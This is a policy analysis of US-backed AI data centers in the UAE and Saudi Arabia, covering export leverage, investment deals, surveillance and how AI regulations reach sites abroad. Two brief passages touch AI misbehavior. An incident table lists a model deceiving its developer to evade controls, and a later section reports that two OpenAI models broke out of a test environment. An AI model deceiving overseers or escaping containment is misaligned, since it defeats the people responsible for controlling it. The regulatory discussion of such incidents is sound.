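In Abu Dhabi, the host has paid for most of what can't be moved. Khazna built the first two buildings and G42 will probably own the chips, an investment of about $7.6 billion for 200 megawatts at Epoch AI's prices. OpenAI brings mainly its models, which it can run elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026) reported at the end of September that OpenAI had not yet signed a lease for Stargate UAE. The report seems to confuse the campus with an Amazon site that Iran hit, so a lender should ask to see the lease. If the report is right, G42 has been building for a tenant that could still back out. Amazon and Microsoft, which run their own cloud data centers in the region, are closer to Vernon's investor.

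Chips also lose importance much faster than a copper mine does. Suppose the UAE seized the first 200 megawatts at the end of 2026 and never received another American chip. The site's 253,000 H100-equivalents would make up about 0.6 percent of the world's AI computing. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, that share would fall to 0.25 percent after one year and 0.1 percent after two. The chips would still run, though, which might satisfy a government that only wanted one good model for its own agencies.

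### What each side could cut off

| What the host controls | A test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Abu Dhabi disconnects the first 200 MW | The servers lose about $86 million in value a month, probably at G42's expense |
| Water | The utility cuts the supply | A site with cooling towers stops within hours, but a dry-cooled one keeps running |
| Land and permits | The government spreads the campus across the country | Tenants accept the new sites or leave |
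| Staff visas | The government expels foreign technicians | Repairs stop, and most replacements would need visas too |
| Capital | MGX skips a developer's next funding round | The developer looks for other investors |
| Right to seize | The state takes the building and chips | It gets working chips but no new ones |

| What the US side controls | A test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Commerce delays approval, as it did in 2025 | Finished buildings stand empty |
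| Spare chips | Deliveries stop and 3 percent of chips fail each year | After five years, 86 percent still work |
| Software | Nvidia stops sending updates | Existing models keep running, but newer ones may not |
| Cloud accounts | Microsoft disables a customer's services, as it did to an Israeli military unit in 2025 | The customer loses access at once, and other governments notice |
| Models | OpenAI withdraws the keys to its encrypted weights | The host switches to an open-weight model |
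| Military protection | Washington withholds weapons | The host may buy elsewhere |

The host country's quickest ways to apply pressure would mostly damage its own property. The United States loses little more than sales when it withholds new chips, and this tactic has already worked. The Commerce Department took six months after the May 2025 announcements to approve the first 35,000 chips for G42, which had sought 100,000 a year. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges.

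Weapons have been a less reliable source of leverage. In January 2021 the UAE signed letters to buy up to 50 American F-35 fighters. The Biden administration paused the sale for review, partly because of the UAE's ties to China, and the UAE withdrew the letters later that year. The war has since made the UAE more dependent on American air defenses, but Washington could hardly threaten to remove them without exposing its own forces at Al Dhafra. The UAE also supplies almost 90 percent of the high-purity aluminum used in certain American defense equipment, including fighter jets. The Congressional Research Service quotes one assessment that "both sides are too dependent on each other" to step back.

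### The terms they agreed

The clearest Emirati commitment is to match the campus with investment in America. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) describes a promise to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Matching all 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion. Under this wording, a loan or a minority stake in a site that Americans would have built anyway might count. MGX's early investment in Stargate may already cover the 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi.

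The match is part of a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, equal to 45 percent of the assets the UAE's sovereign funds manage. That averages $140 billion a year, four times the total Emirati direct investment that the White House counted for 2023. BIS's figure of more than $1 trillion in Emirati direct investment must therefore include pledges or other holdings. The Emirati trade minister said in July that the program was ahead of schedule. The UAE Embassy also reports progress in every sector, but the same account expects 500 megawatts in Abu Dhabi by the end of 2026, and Khazna has so far finished only 200.

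In return, the UAE expected to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. G42 would have received a fifth of them for its own use, and American companies would have used the rest. G42's 100,000 chips would need about 230 megawatts, more than the first two buildings provide. The July 2026 rule has no such split, so G42's share now depends on its contracts and on how many chips it can buy. Humain already provides cloud services to Saudi ministries, and it plans to host both foreign tenants and its own customers at the larger sites.

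### Gulf money in American AI companies

MGX has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2026 it also took a 15 percent stake in TikTok's American business, after the Trump administration encouraged it to join the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX Weigh 45% TikTok Stake, Board Seats* (2025). Saudi Arabia's Humain announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in February 2026.

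A fund with a minority stake in an AI developer has influence because the developer may want its money in the next funding round. The stake itself doesn't let the fund decide where the developer trains its models or whom it serves. In a staff memo that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that the prospect of more money gives Gulf investors some soft power. That influence fades if a developer can raise the same sum elsewhere.

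These holdings also give Washington leverage over the Gulf. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported that Cerebras, an American chipmaker whose biggest customer was G42, had to delay its stock market listing because of G42's stake of only about 1 percent. By December 2025 Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor. In a serious dispute, the United States could freeze Emirati assets, as it froze Russian central bank reserves in 2022, and the UAE's matching investment adds to the assets it could lose.

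### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, where a foreign state's law governs the data. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* lists Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies" among the region's attractions. Saudi Arabia's technology regulator published its version, the draft Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025. The law would let a foreign government keep data in the kingdom under that government's own law, with protections like those of an embassy. It would also let a cloud company host customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, whose courts could issue orders that Saudi courts would help enforce.

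Such a law would stop local courts from getting a customer's data by ordering the building's owner to hand it over. It would not protect the site from a power cut or a missile, and the host could repeal it. Ordinary embassies are safer because each government has diplomats in the other's capital and fears retaliation. The Gulf states could recreate this protection by storing their own records in the countries that store data with them.

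### The crypto deals

Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee allege that private payments helped the UAE get its chips. The allegations concern Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, and World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| MGX used World Liberty's stablecoin for its $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance | World Liberty announced it in May 2025 |
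| A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million, four days before Trump's inauguration | The Wall Street Journal reported it in January 2026 |
| The Trump family's companies received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family's at least $31 million | Press reports |
| G42's chief executive and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board | The Democrats' report |
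| These deals caused the chip approvals | No public evidence |

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer keeps worth one dollar by holding a dollar in reserve for each one. The issuer keeps the interest on the reserves, so MGX's choice of token was worth money to the issuer. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites an estimate that $2 billion in reserves would earn $80 million a year at 4 percent, with about $30 million going to the Trump family. The report lists ten policy decisions after the stake purchase that favored the UAE. It also describes MGX as Sheikh Tahnoon's own company, although MGX is a state-backed fund.

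Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who praised G42's monitoring plan, rejected the accusation at a congressional hearing in February. He said the accusation assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, but that the administration wants to export AI chips. Trump has said that his sons handle the business and that he did not know about the Emirati investment. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, found no evidence in the July rule that the deals had influenced the Commerce Department.

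On the day it approved the UAE's chips, Commerce gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same 35,000-chip allowance, and nobody has reported a Saudi stake in World Liberty. This weakens the case that the payments bought the November 2025 approval, although the Trump family's business also licenses its name to Saudi developments. The July 2026 rule favored only the UAE, so the Saudi comparison can't show whether the payments influenced it. The Emirati role in the war is a plausible reason for that rule, but the timing and the unusual promise to MGX justify the hearings that Senate Democrats have requested.

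An investor in the campus faces a risk even if nobody did anything improper, because G42's approval expires three months after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Senator Warren is in line to chair the committee that oversees export controls.

### Turning G42 into an American company

The April 2027 deadline is the strongest use of American leverage so far. Washington has asked G42, a national champion chaired by the Emirati president's brother, to stop being an Emirati company. Just Security mentions a reported Emirati promise that Americans would own most of the company. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option is to set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment,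 and its owners have made no final decision. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake already hold minority stakes.

Observers disagree about who has gained more. TNW's article argues that each G42 concession, from removing Chinese equipment to accepting monitoring, has earned only temporary permission. Just Security argues that the United States gave away control over computing in July without getting new security commitments or any visible change in the UAE's relations with China or Russia. Both accounts can be true. G42 made most of the concessions because it needs the chips, while the Emirati state kept its freedom to choose its partners.

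TNW's article also calls American ownership the only structure that needs no renewal. American ownership would remove the April deadline, but BIS issued the July rule without asking for public comment and could amend it the same way. A sale would also bring back Vernon's problem, because the new owners would hold buildings and chips they could not move, under a government that controlled the power and land and had already been paid. Since the United States has no investment treaty with the UAE, the buyers might want a partner from a country that does. UNCTAD's *United Arab Emirates* lists a treaty with Japan in force since 2020, which might help SoftBank, one of the Stargate partners.

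### Other suppliers

Gulf companies know they depend on Nvidia. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi-based G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (2025) relayed a single-source Semafor story that G42 was looking to AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm for some of the campus's chips. All three suppliers are American, so buying from them would improve G42's position with Nvidia but not with Washington.

After the announcement in November 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would step down, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, that the Gulf deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive. Hancock found that Gulf governments were more immediately worried that the upheaval would make Washington slower to approve exports.

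China is the obvious alternative supplier, but its companies could not equip these sites soon. China has received only about a tenth of the AI computing sold or made since 2022, and its buyers still smuggle in American chips. A Gulf state that chose Chinese chips would probably also lose access to American ones. A threat to buy from China is more credible for telecom networks and AI models. Washington has pressed Riyadh over Huawei's network equipment since 2019, but *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that Saudi Arabia has so far avoided the kind of separation from China that Microsoft required of G42. Saudi Arabia has therefore kept more freedom to buy from China than the UAE has. That freedom will give it more leverage if Chinese chip production grows, though TNW's article reports that China is considering export controls of its own.

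Models are the easiest part to replace. G42's chief executive called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). G42 could run an open model on its own disks without OpenAI's permission. Gulf investors are also backing French companies. For example, MGX is investing in a Paris data center for the AI developer Mistral.

Gulf governments hope to gain leverage of their own eventually. According to the Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, they expect that supplying both energy and computing would strengthen their position in the world economy. The comparison with oil is weak for now because the UAE produces 4 percent of the world's oil from its own reserves, while the full campus would run on imported chips and make up about 1.4 percent of projected data center capacity in 2031.

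### Surveillance

Human rights critics object that computing power helps authoritarian governments watch their people, and the record supports their concern. Senate Democrats cite a New York Times report that G42's chief executive once ran a messaging app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent, in a case about passing on users' private data.

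This kind of surveillance takes little computing. Suppose the UAE wanted a language model to read 10,000 tokens a day, roughly 7,500 words, from each of its 10 million residents. That is 100 billion tokens a day, or about 1.2 million a second. At the 100,000 tokens a second per rack assumed earlier, a dozen racks could do it. The 35,000 chips Commerce approved in 2025 would fill almost 490 racks, so a limit on chip numbers would not prevent surveillance unless it were close to a ban.

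Supporters of the sales argue that refusing them would leave the same governments free to buy Chinese systems with no conditions, while American suppliers can set rules and withdraw service. In 2025, for example, Microsoft disabled the Israeli unit's services after press reports that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. War on the Rocks similarly argues for tying AI infrastructure to safeguards, but warns that this leverage is fragile without enforceable compliance.

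The July rule did not use that leverage. It lets Emirati government agencies obtain AI chips without a license and sets no condition on surveillance. It also makes them eligible for a license exception covering goods that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, including some fingerprint and voice-identification equipment. Microsoft could act because the calls were on its own cloud, and no American company has that control over chips that an Emirati agency owns. For OpenAI's or Microsoft's own services in the Gulf, the supporters' argument holds if the contracts ban mass surveillance and let the company investigate and cut off a government customer.

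## Keeping models abroad under regulators' oversight

OpenAI and Microsoft can police their customers in Abu Dhabi through contracts, but governments also want to regulate the companies themselves. Putting the computers abroad makes this harder for some rules than for others, depending on what each rule applies to.

| The rule attaches to | Example | Effect of moving the computers to Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
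| The company | White House accord of September 2026 | None, if the same company is in charge |
| The model | California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations | None, because operations count wherever the chips are |
| The market | EU AI Act | None, if the developer still sells in Europe |
| The building | Inspections, planning permits | The host government decides |

Many laws combine these. California's, for example, depends on both the size of the model and the revenue of the company.

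### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the widest reach of the rules now in force. Article 2(1)(a), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is located. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts selling access over the internet as placing a model on the market. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi and sold it in Germany, it would have the same duties under the Act as if it had trained the model in Texas.

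The EU AI Act may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, whether it was trained in Abu Dhabi or Texas. Article 2(8) excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. But the Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could perform 10²⁵ operations in under two days, so a developer planning a frontier run there would know in advance that it would cross the threshold. It should therefore give notice if it intends to sell the model in Europe, but if it intends to keep the model for its own researchers, it can argue that the Act doesn't apply. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market only in some cases, such as when that use is essential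 to a service for other people.

The Commission's AI Office can also test models itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it request access to a model through technical means, including source code. Article 2(2) of the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extends this access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The regulation has been in force since August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

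European officials can't enter a Khazna data center without Emirati consent, but they would seldom need to, because a copy of the same weights on a server in Dublin gives the same answers. Access to the Abu Dhabi site would matter if evaluators wanted its logs or the software around the model. The regulation requires the provider to remove obstacles, so OpenAI would be responsible if G42 refused to let regulators in. OpenAI should therefore write a right of access for regulators into its lease.

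Article 2(3) lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that would track the evaluators. This could conflict with the continuous logging that G42 relies on to show Washington that it is guarding its American chips. Holding the evaluation at another site would avoid the problem.

The Act also indirectly covers the data center itself. The Commission's FAQ lists protecting a model's physical infrastructure among the duties for models with systemic risk, so the AI Office could ask OpenAI how it secures the servers in Abu Dhabi.

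*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or more than 9 billion euros for Google's parent company. The Commission can also order a model off the market while it investigates. The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

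Staffing limits the Office more than geography does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025*. Section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition doesn't mention where the training happens. Tech Policy Press reports that "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish their approach to catastrophic risks.

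California courts presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature says so. That presumption would help OpenAI very little, because the law's main duties are to write and publish documents and send reports, which the company does at its San Francisco headquarters.

SB 53 also covers some models that EU law might not. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This duty would apply even if OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi and never released it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, much lower than the EU's.

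### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

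The accord, as described, has no geographic limit, so OpenAI's promises cover Abu Dhabi and xAI's cover its planned Saudi site. But the companies can break them without legal consequences. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has since agreed to form its safety team and hire its auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors' findings.

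G42, Humain, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle did not sign the accord. At Stargate UAE, it binds OpenAI, which uses the chips, but not the company that probably owns them. An auditor who wanted to see how technicians handle the racks would need G42's permission. OpenAI could settle this now by including foreign sites in the audit contract and getting G42's written agreement.

| Rule | OpenAI trains a model in Abu Dhabi | OpenAI runs a released model there | G42 trains its own model there |
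|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(1)(a) | Applies if OpenAI will sell the model in the EU | Applies if OpenAI sells the model in the EU | Applies only if the model reaches the EU market |
| SB 53, section 22757.11 | Applies above 10²⁶ operations | Applies above 10²⁶ operations | Doubtful, and hard to enforce |
| White House accord | Applies, voluntarily | Applies, voluntarily | Does not apply |

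### Proposals that depend on seeing or stopping a training run

None of the rules above gives a government the power to stop a training run. Duball describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the loudest voice for pacing frontier development. The proposals in that debate include government power to block training, evaluators who work inside AI companies, reporting of large clusters, and international checks on computing. A data center's location matters much more for these proposals than for the rules above.

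A power to block training would work abroad if it applied to people as well as places. OpenAI's engineers can start and stop a run in Abu Dhabi from San Francisco, so an American order to the company would normally be enough to stop one. The October 2022 chip controls set a precedent by restricting Americans, wherever they were, from helping certain Chinese chip factories. A law written that way would cover OpenAI's American staff in Abu Dhabi but not Emirati engineers at G42, who could continue the run if they had the weights and the software in readable form.

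Evaluators inside a company need access to its staff, test results and unreleased models. Most of these are at the head office or reachable from there, so a Gulf site would hinder evaluators less than it would hinder chip inspectors. The evaluators would still need to know that the site exists and what runs on it.

Whether a cluster must be reported depends on who owns the machines. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would exceed it, with a peak of about 1.6 × 10²⁰. But the detailed rule BIS proposed in 2024 put the duty to report on US persons, which would have left out G42, the owner. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finished the rule, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now marks it as defunct.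 PPC Land reports that Trump's own order of June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary review of frontier models before their release. That review would examine finished models, so it would not reveal a training run in progress.

### What an American inspector could do in the Gulf

International law does not allow one state's officials to use police powers in another state without its consent. An American inspector could do a great deal without leaving the United States:

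- require OpenAI to hand over records that it controls, including many that it stores abroad;
- question its employees under oath;
- order it to stop a run, if Congress created that power.

With Emirati consent, the inspector could also visit the campus and count chips, as the BIS officer in the UAE can already do. The inspector could not enter uninvited, seize a server, force G42's staff to answer questions or switch off the power. The same limits apply in Saudi Arabia.

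To go further, Washington would need an agreement with the host government that settles how much notice inspectors give, which rooms and logs they may see, whether they may bring their own equipment, and how they protect the secrets of the host and other customers. The agreement would also need a penalty for refusing entry. The US Food and Drug Administration's inspections of foreign drug factories are a useful model. US law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker refuses an inspection, so the factory loses the American market. An AI agreement could similarly cut off chip supplies to a data center that refuses inspectors.

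The UAE has accepted foreign inspectors before. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation, and international inspectors monitor its Barakah reactors. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, has long resisted giving up enrichment. The UAE precedent makes an AI inspection agreement with Abu Dhabi plausible, but inspecting AI would be harder. Nuclear inspectors mainly account for uranium, which they can weigh and seal. AI inspectors would also have to find out what the chips had computed, in buildings that may hold Emirati government data.

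### What Emirati and Saudi law requires

Neither country appears to have a general AI law like the EU's. The UAE published a voluntary charter of AI principles in 2024, and the Saudi data and AI authority, SDAIA, has issued voluntary ethics principles and voluntary guidance on generative AI.

The binding rules mostly concern personal data. The UAE's 2021 data protection law excludes government data and the government bodies that handle it. Saudi Arabia's law has been fully enforceable since September 2024, with SDAIA as the regulator. Neither law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to notify anyone before a large training run. The draft Saudi law on data embassies would further reduce the kingdom's role by putting some data centers under foreign law.

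Even with stricter laws, the regulators would lack independence. In January 2024, Abu Dhabi created a council to set its AI policy, with G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, as its head and G42's chief executive as a member. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both SDAIA and Humain. Such regulators are unlikely to put much pressure on an American developer, and people outside the Gulf should not rely on them to catch a problem.

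### Models that Gulf states own

State ownership does not exempt a company from the EU AI Act. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and Article 2(4) narrowly exempts foreign authorities that cooperate with Europe on law enforcement. Neither exemption would cover a chatbot that G42 or Humain sold in France.

An Emirati developer could fall under the Act without selling in Europe itself. The law firm Freshfields explains that if a developer supplies a model outside the Union and its customer builds it into a product for the EU market, the developer generally counts as the provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly excluding such use, for example in its license.

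G42 and Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, also signed the voluntary safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. G42 published a safety framework the following year. Humain did not exist at the time of the summit.

A large gap in oversight remains. If G42 trained a powerful model solely for Emirati government agencies, no foreign AI regulator would have authority over the model, and the UAE's regulator would answer partly to G42's chairman. The main outside check would be the US government's control over G42's access to more chips.

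### Reporting an incident at a Gulf site

| Incident | Whom the developer has to tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights of a model with systemic risk on the EU market | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay"; five days for companies that follow the EU's code of practice |
| The same theft, under SB 53 | Nobody, unless it leads to death or injury | None |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls, greatly raising the risk of catastrophe | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
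| An incident under SB 53 puts people in imminent danger | An appropriate authority | 24 hours |
| Saudi users' personal data leaks | SDAIA, if the leak may cause harm | 72 hours |
| A missile disables the site | Nobody, under these laws | None |

Mayer Brown (2025) gives the deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours. The 24-hour report goes to the appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. If the danger is in Abu Dhabi, that could be the Emirati police, and it might be two weeks before anyone in the United States hears of it. California can pass the 15-day report on to the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes, but the public can't obtain it through a records request.

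SB 53's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. At a site where G42's staff run the machines, they may notice an incident before the developer does and tell their own government first. The contract should therefore require G42 to inform the developer within hours.

Reporting to regulators has already fallen short in a case that involved no foreign data center. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

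### Does building abroad let developers escape?

Building a data center abroad mostly doesn't exempt a developer from the AI rules now in force, because they apply based on the company, the model or the market. A developer can avoid the EU AI Act by not selling in Europe, whether its data centers are in Texas or Abu Dhabi. There is also little federal regulation to escape, because the United States relies on voluntary commitments. Building in Abu Dhabi does avoid local permit fights such as the one in Tucson.

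The claim becomes stronger if Congress passes a law that applies only to training on American soil. Even then, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be too small for the largest runs. A run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations, 20 times California's threshold, would take about a year there. The full gigawatt, with eight times the computing, could finish it in about six weeks. Congress could keep American companies from avoiding the law by applying it wherever they train, but it would need some other leverage over G42, which is Emirati.

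American export rules still apply to chips after delivery, as supporters of the Gulf projects point out and the November 2026 limits on renting to Chinese companies show. These rules restrict who can use the chips and prohibit certain uses, but no published condition requires a Gulf operator to test a model for dangerous abilities, report a training run or admit a safety evaluator.

BIS could add such conditions to Humain's licenses and to G42's renewal in April 2027. It would have to amend the July rule to do the same for the American companies on the UAE list, but Congress can regulate them at home.

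The weakness of this approach is its penalty. If an operator broke the conditions, BIS could withhold new chips, but that would not stop a training run on chips already installed.

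## Comparing a Gulf site with building elsewhere

Developers avoid few AI rules by building a data center abroad, so the choice of country depends mostly on speed, cost and risk. A developer who wants a large cluster can build in the United States, in the Gulf, or in an allied country with plentiful water and power, such as Canada or Finland. Governments face a similar choice when they decide which countries can receive the chips.

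### Speed, cost and the other differences

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled a 100-megawatt AI site in ten countries for *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They estimated each site's value, meaning its future cash flows discounted to the present. Speed had the largest effect on value. A one-year delay reduced an American site's value by $543 million, or about 5.5 percent, while doubling its electricity price reduced it by $441 million. A site filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips can bring in nearly $200 million a month at first, and in the United States power costs less than a tenth of annual revenue.

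| | United States | Eight other countries, mostly allies | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months from approval to first operation | 24 | 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea, 42 in Germany | 22 before the war |
| Value compared with a US site | Baseline | Lower | 3.5% higher before the war, 1.7% to 7.8% lower in two war scenarios |
| Cost per megawatt | About $38 million | Similar, because computers dominate | Similar |
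| Capital | Technology companies' profits, some debt | Company money, large pension funds | State funds |
| Distance to users | Acceptable for chatbots | Close to users whose data must stay in the country | Close to the Middle East and South Asia |
| Local opposition | Growing | Varies | The government can override it |

The UAE's lead in speed over the United States is doubtful. The UAE's 22-month figure comes largely from Stargate UAE, a national priority, so the fair comparison is with America's fastest projects. OpenAI's Abilene campus began operating about 16 months after construction started, and Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana had nearly 500 megawatts online within 18 months. Builders in Abu Dhabi took 18 months to finish two buildings that are still being commissioned.

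Cheap land and labor can't change the cost of a data center much. Servers and networks make up about two-thirds of the cost in Epoch AI's estimate, and their prices are similar everywhere. Middle East AI News' *UAE could invest billions of dollars in overseas data centres* cites figures from the consultancy Turner & Townsend that put building costs at $8.35 million per megawatt in the UAE and $10 million in Saudi Arabia. The difference of $1.65 million is about 4 percent of the total cost, including servers and networks.

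*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, also finds similar total costs in the United States and the UAE. Energy is cheaper in the United States, but construction costs more and permits take longer. The estimate leaves out differences in the wait for a grid connection. GovAI suggests that American companies may be going to the UAE for subsidies, for other business there, or to guard against delays at home.

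The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so they can afford a gigawatt data center without Gulf money. A developer like OpenAI, which rents its computers, needs outside capital more. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, describes Gulf state investment as often strategic and less sensitive to price, so a state fund may accept a lower return than a bank would. But a developer can get this money without building in the Gulf, since MGX has invested in Stargate in the United States and in a Paris data center.

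Distance from users matters little for chatbots, but data laws can matter a lot. A Gulf site is no more useful than a Texas one to a customer who has to keep records in Germany. The Gulf's clearest advantage is that its governments can overrule local opposition. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the broadest efforts will succeed. Overruling objections saves time but leaves residents harmed by a project with little recourse.

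### How long Americans wait for power

Published figures on the wait for an American grid connection range from one year to more than eight, mostly because they cover different places. The IEA gives one to three years for the country as a whole. Spencer Ogden's *Why Are Data Centers Waiting Years for a Grid Connection?* cites an average of more than four years in the main markets, from the property firm JLL. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor gives seven years for a 100-megawatt connection in Northern Virginia, the busiest market. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* reports waits of more than eight years in some cases on PJM, the grid that includes Northern Virginia.

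Another common figure, a median of five years, is for new power stations. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that stations that opened in 2025 took that long to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially. This wait also affects data centers, because a utility can't supply another gigawatt until it has the generating capacity.

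Developers avoid the longest waits by choosing their sites carefully and bringing their own power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 30 months for a grid-connected American site and 18 months for one that starts on its own gas turbines or engines. Demand for that equipment is making on-site power slower to install. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives lead times of two to four years for large turbines and one to three years for gas engines.

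Texas shows how much the queues overstate demand. Requests from large customers to connect to its main grid reached about 410 gigawatts in April 2026, more than four times the record demand. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that developers drop two-thirds of data center requests when they have to pay. The remaining third would still be about 1.5 times the record, so the shortage is real. An insurance specialist at Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50 to 60 percent of American data center projects would miss the one-to-two-year schedule their developers want.

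### The case for the Gulf

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, presents the Gulf as a new source of power just as American grids "hit their physical limits". It forecast more than 6 gigawatts of operating data centers in the Middle East by 2030, and expected G42 alone to order hundreds of thousands of chips for 2026. Deliveries have been far slower. Just Security reports that only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 before the July 2026 rule.

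In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) of the Middle East Institute describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon" that the country with the most computing capacity will win. On this view, the United States should add capacity through partners as well as at home. Soliman also sees the Gulf deals as a model that countries in Africa and South Asia could copy, building on American rather than Chinese technology.

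The Trump administration makes the same case to allies. Israel, the UAE and Qatar signed a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). The declaration sets out a "common understanding" of sensitive technologies and proposes five working groups, but it doesn't yet commit anyone to an American standard. CSET notes that US officials have promoted Stargate UAE as a way to keep Gulf infrastructure under American rather than Chinese influence.

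### The case against

Few critics want to keep American companies out of the Gulf altogether. CSET supports the partnerships but warns that without enforceable rules they could become "technically American, but strategically unaligned" with the United States. CNAS also favors cooperation with safeguards. The disagreement is mostly about how many chips should go to the Gulf and on what conditions.

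Phillips-Robins and colleagues would put most foreign capacity in democracies. By their reasoning, a chip in Finland serves American interests better than the same chip in Abu Dhabi. They object to the Gulf governments' ties to China and interest in using AI for surveillance, and they doubt that the region has enough electricity. The six Gulf states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. The 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would use about 5 percent of the Gulf total.

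A Just Security article criticizing the July rule predicts that Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel will ask for the same terms. The article shares two authors with the Carnegie model. It also warns that lifting the license requirement removed limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centers in the UAE, but BIS restored much of that protection in November.

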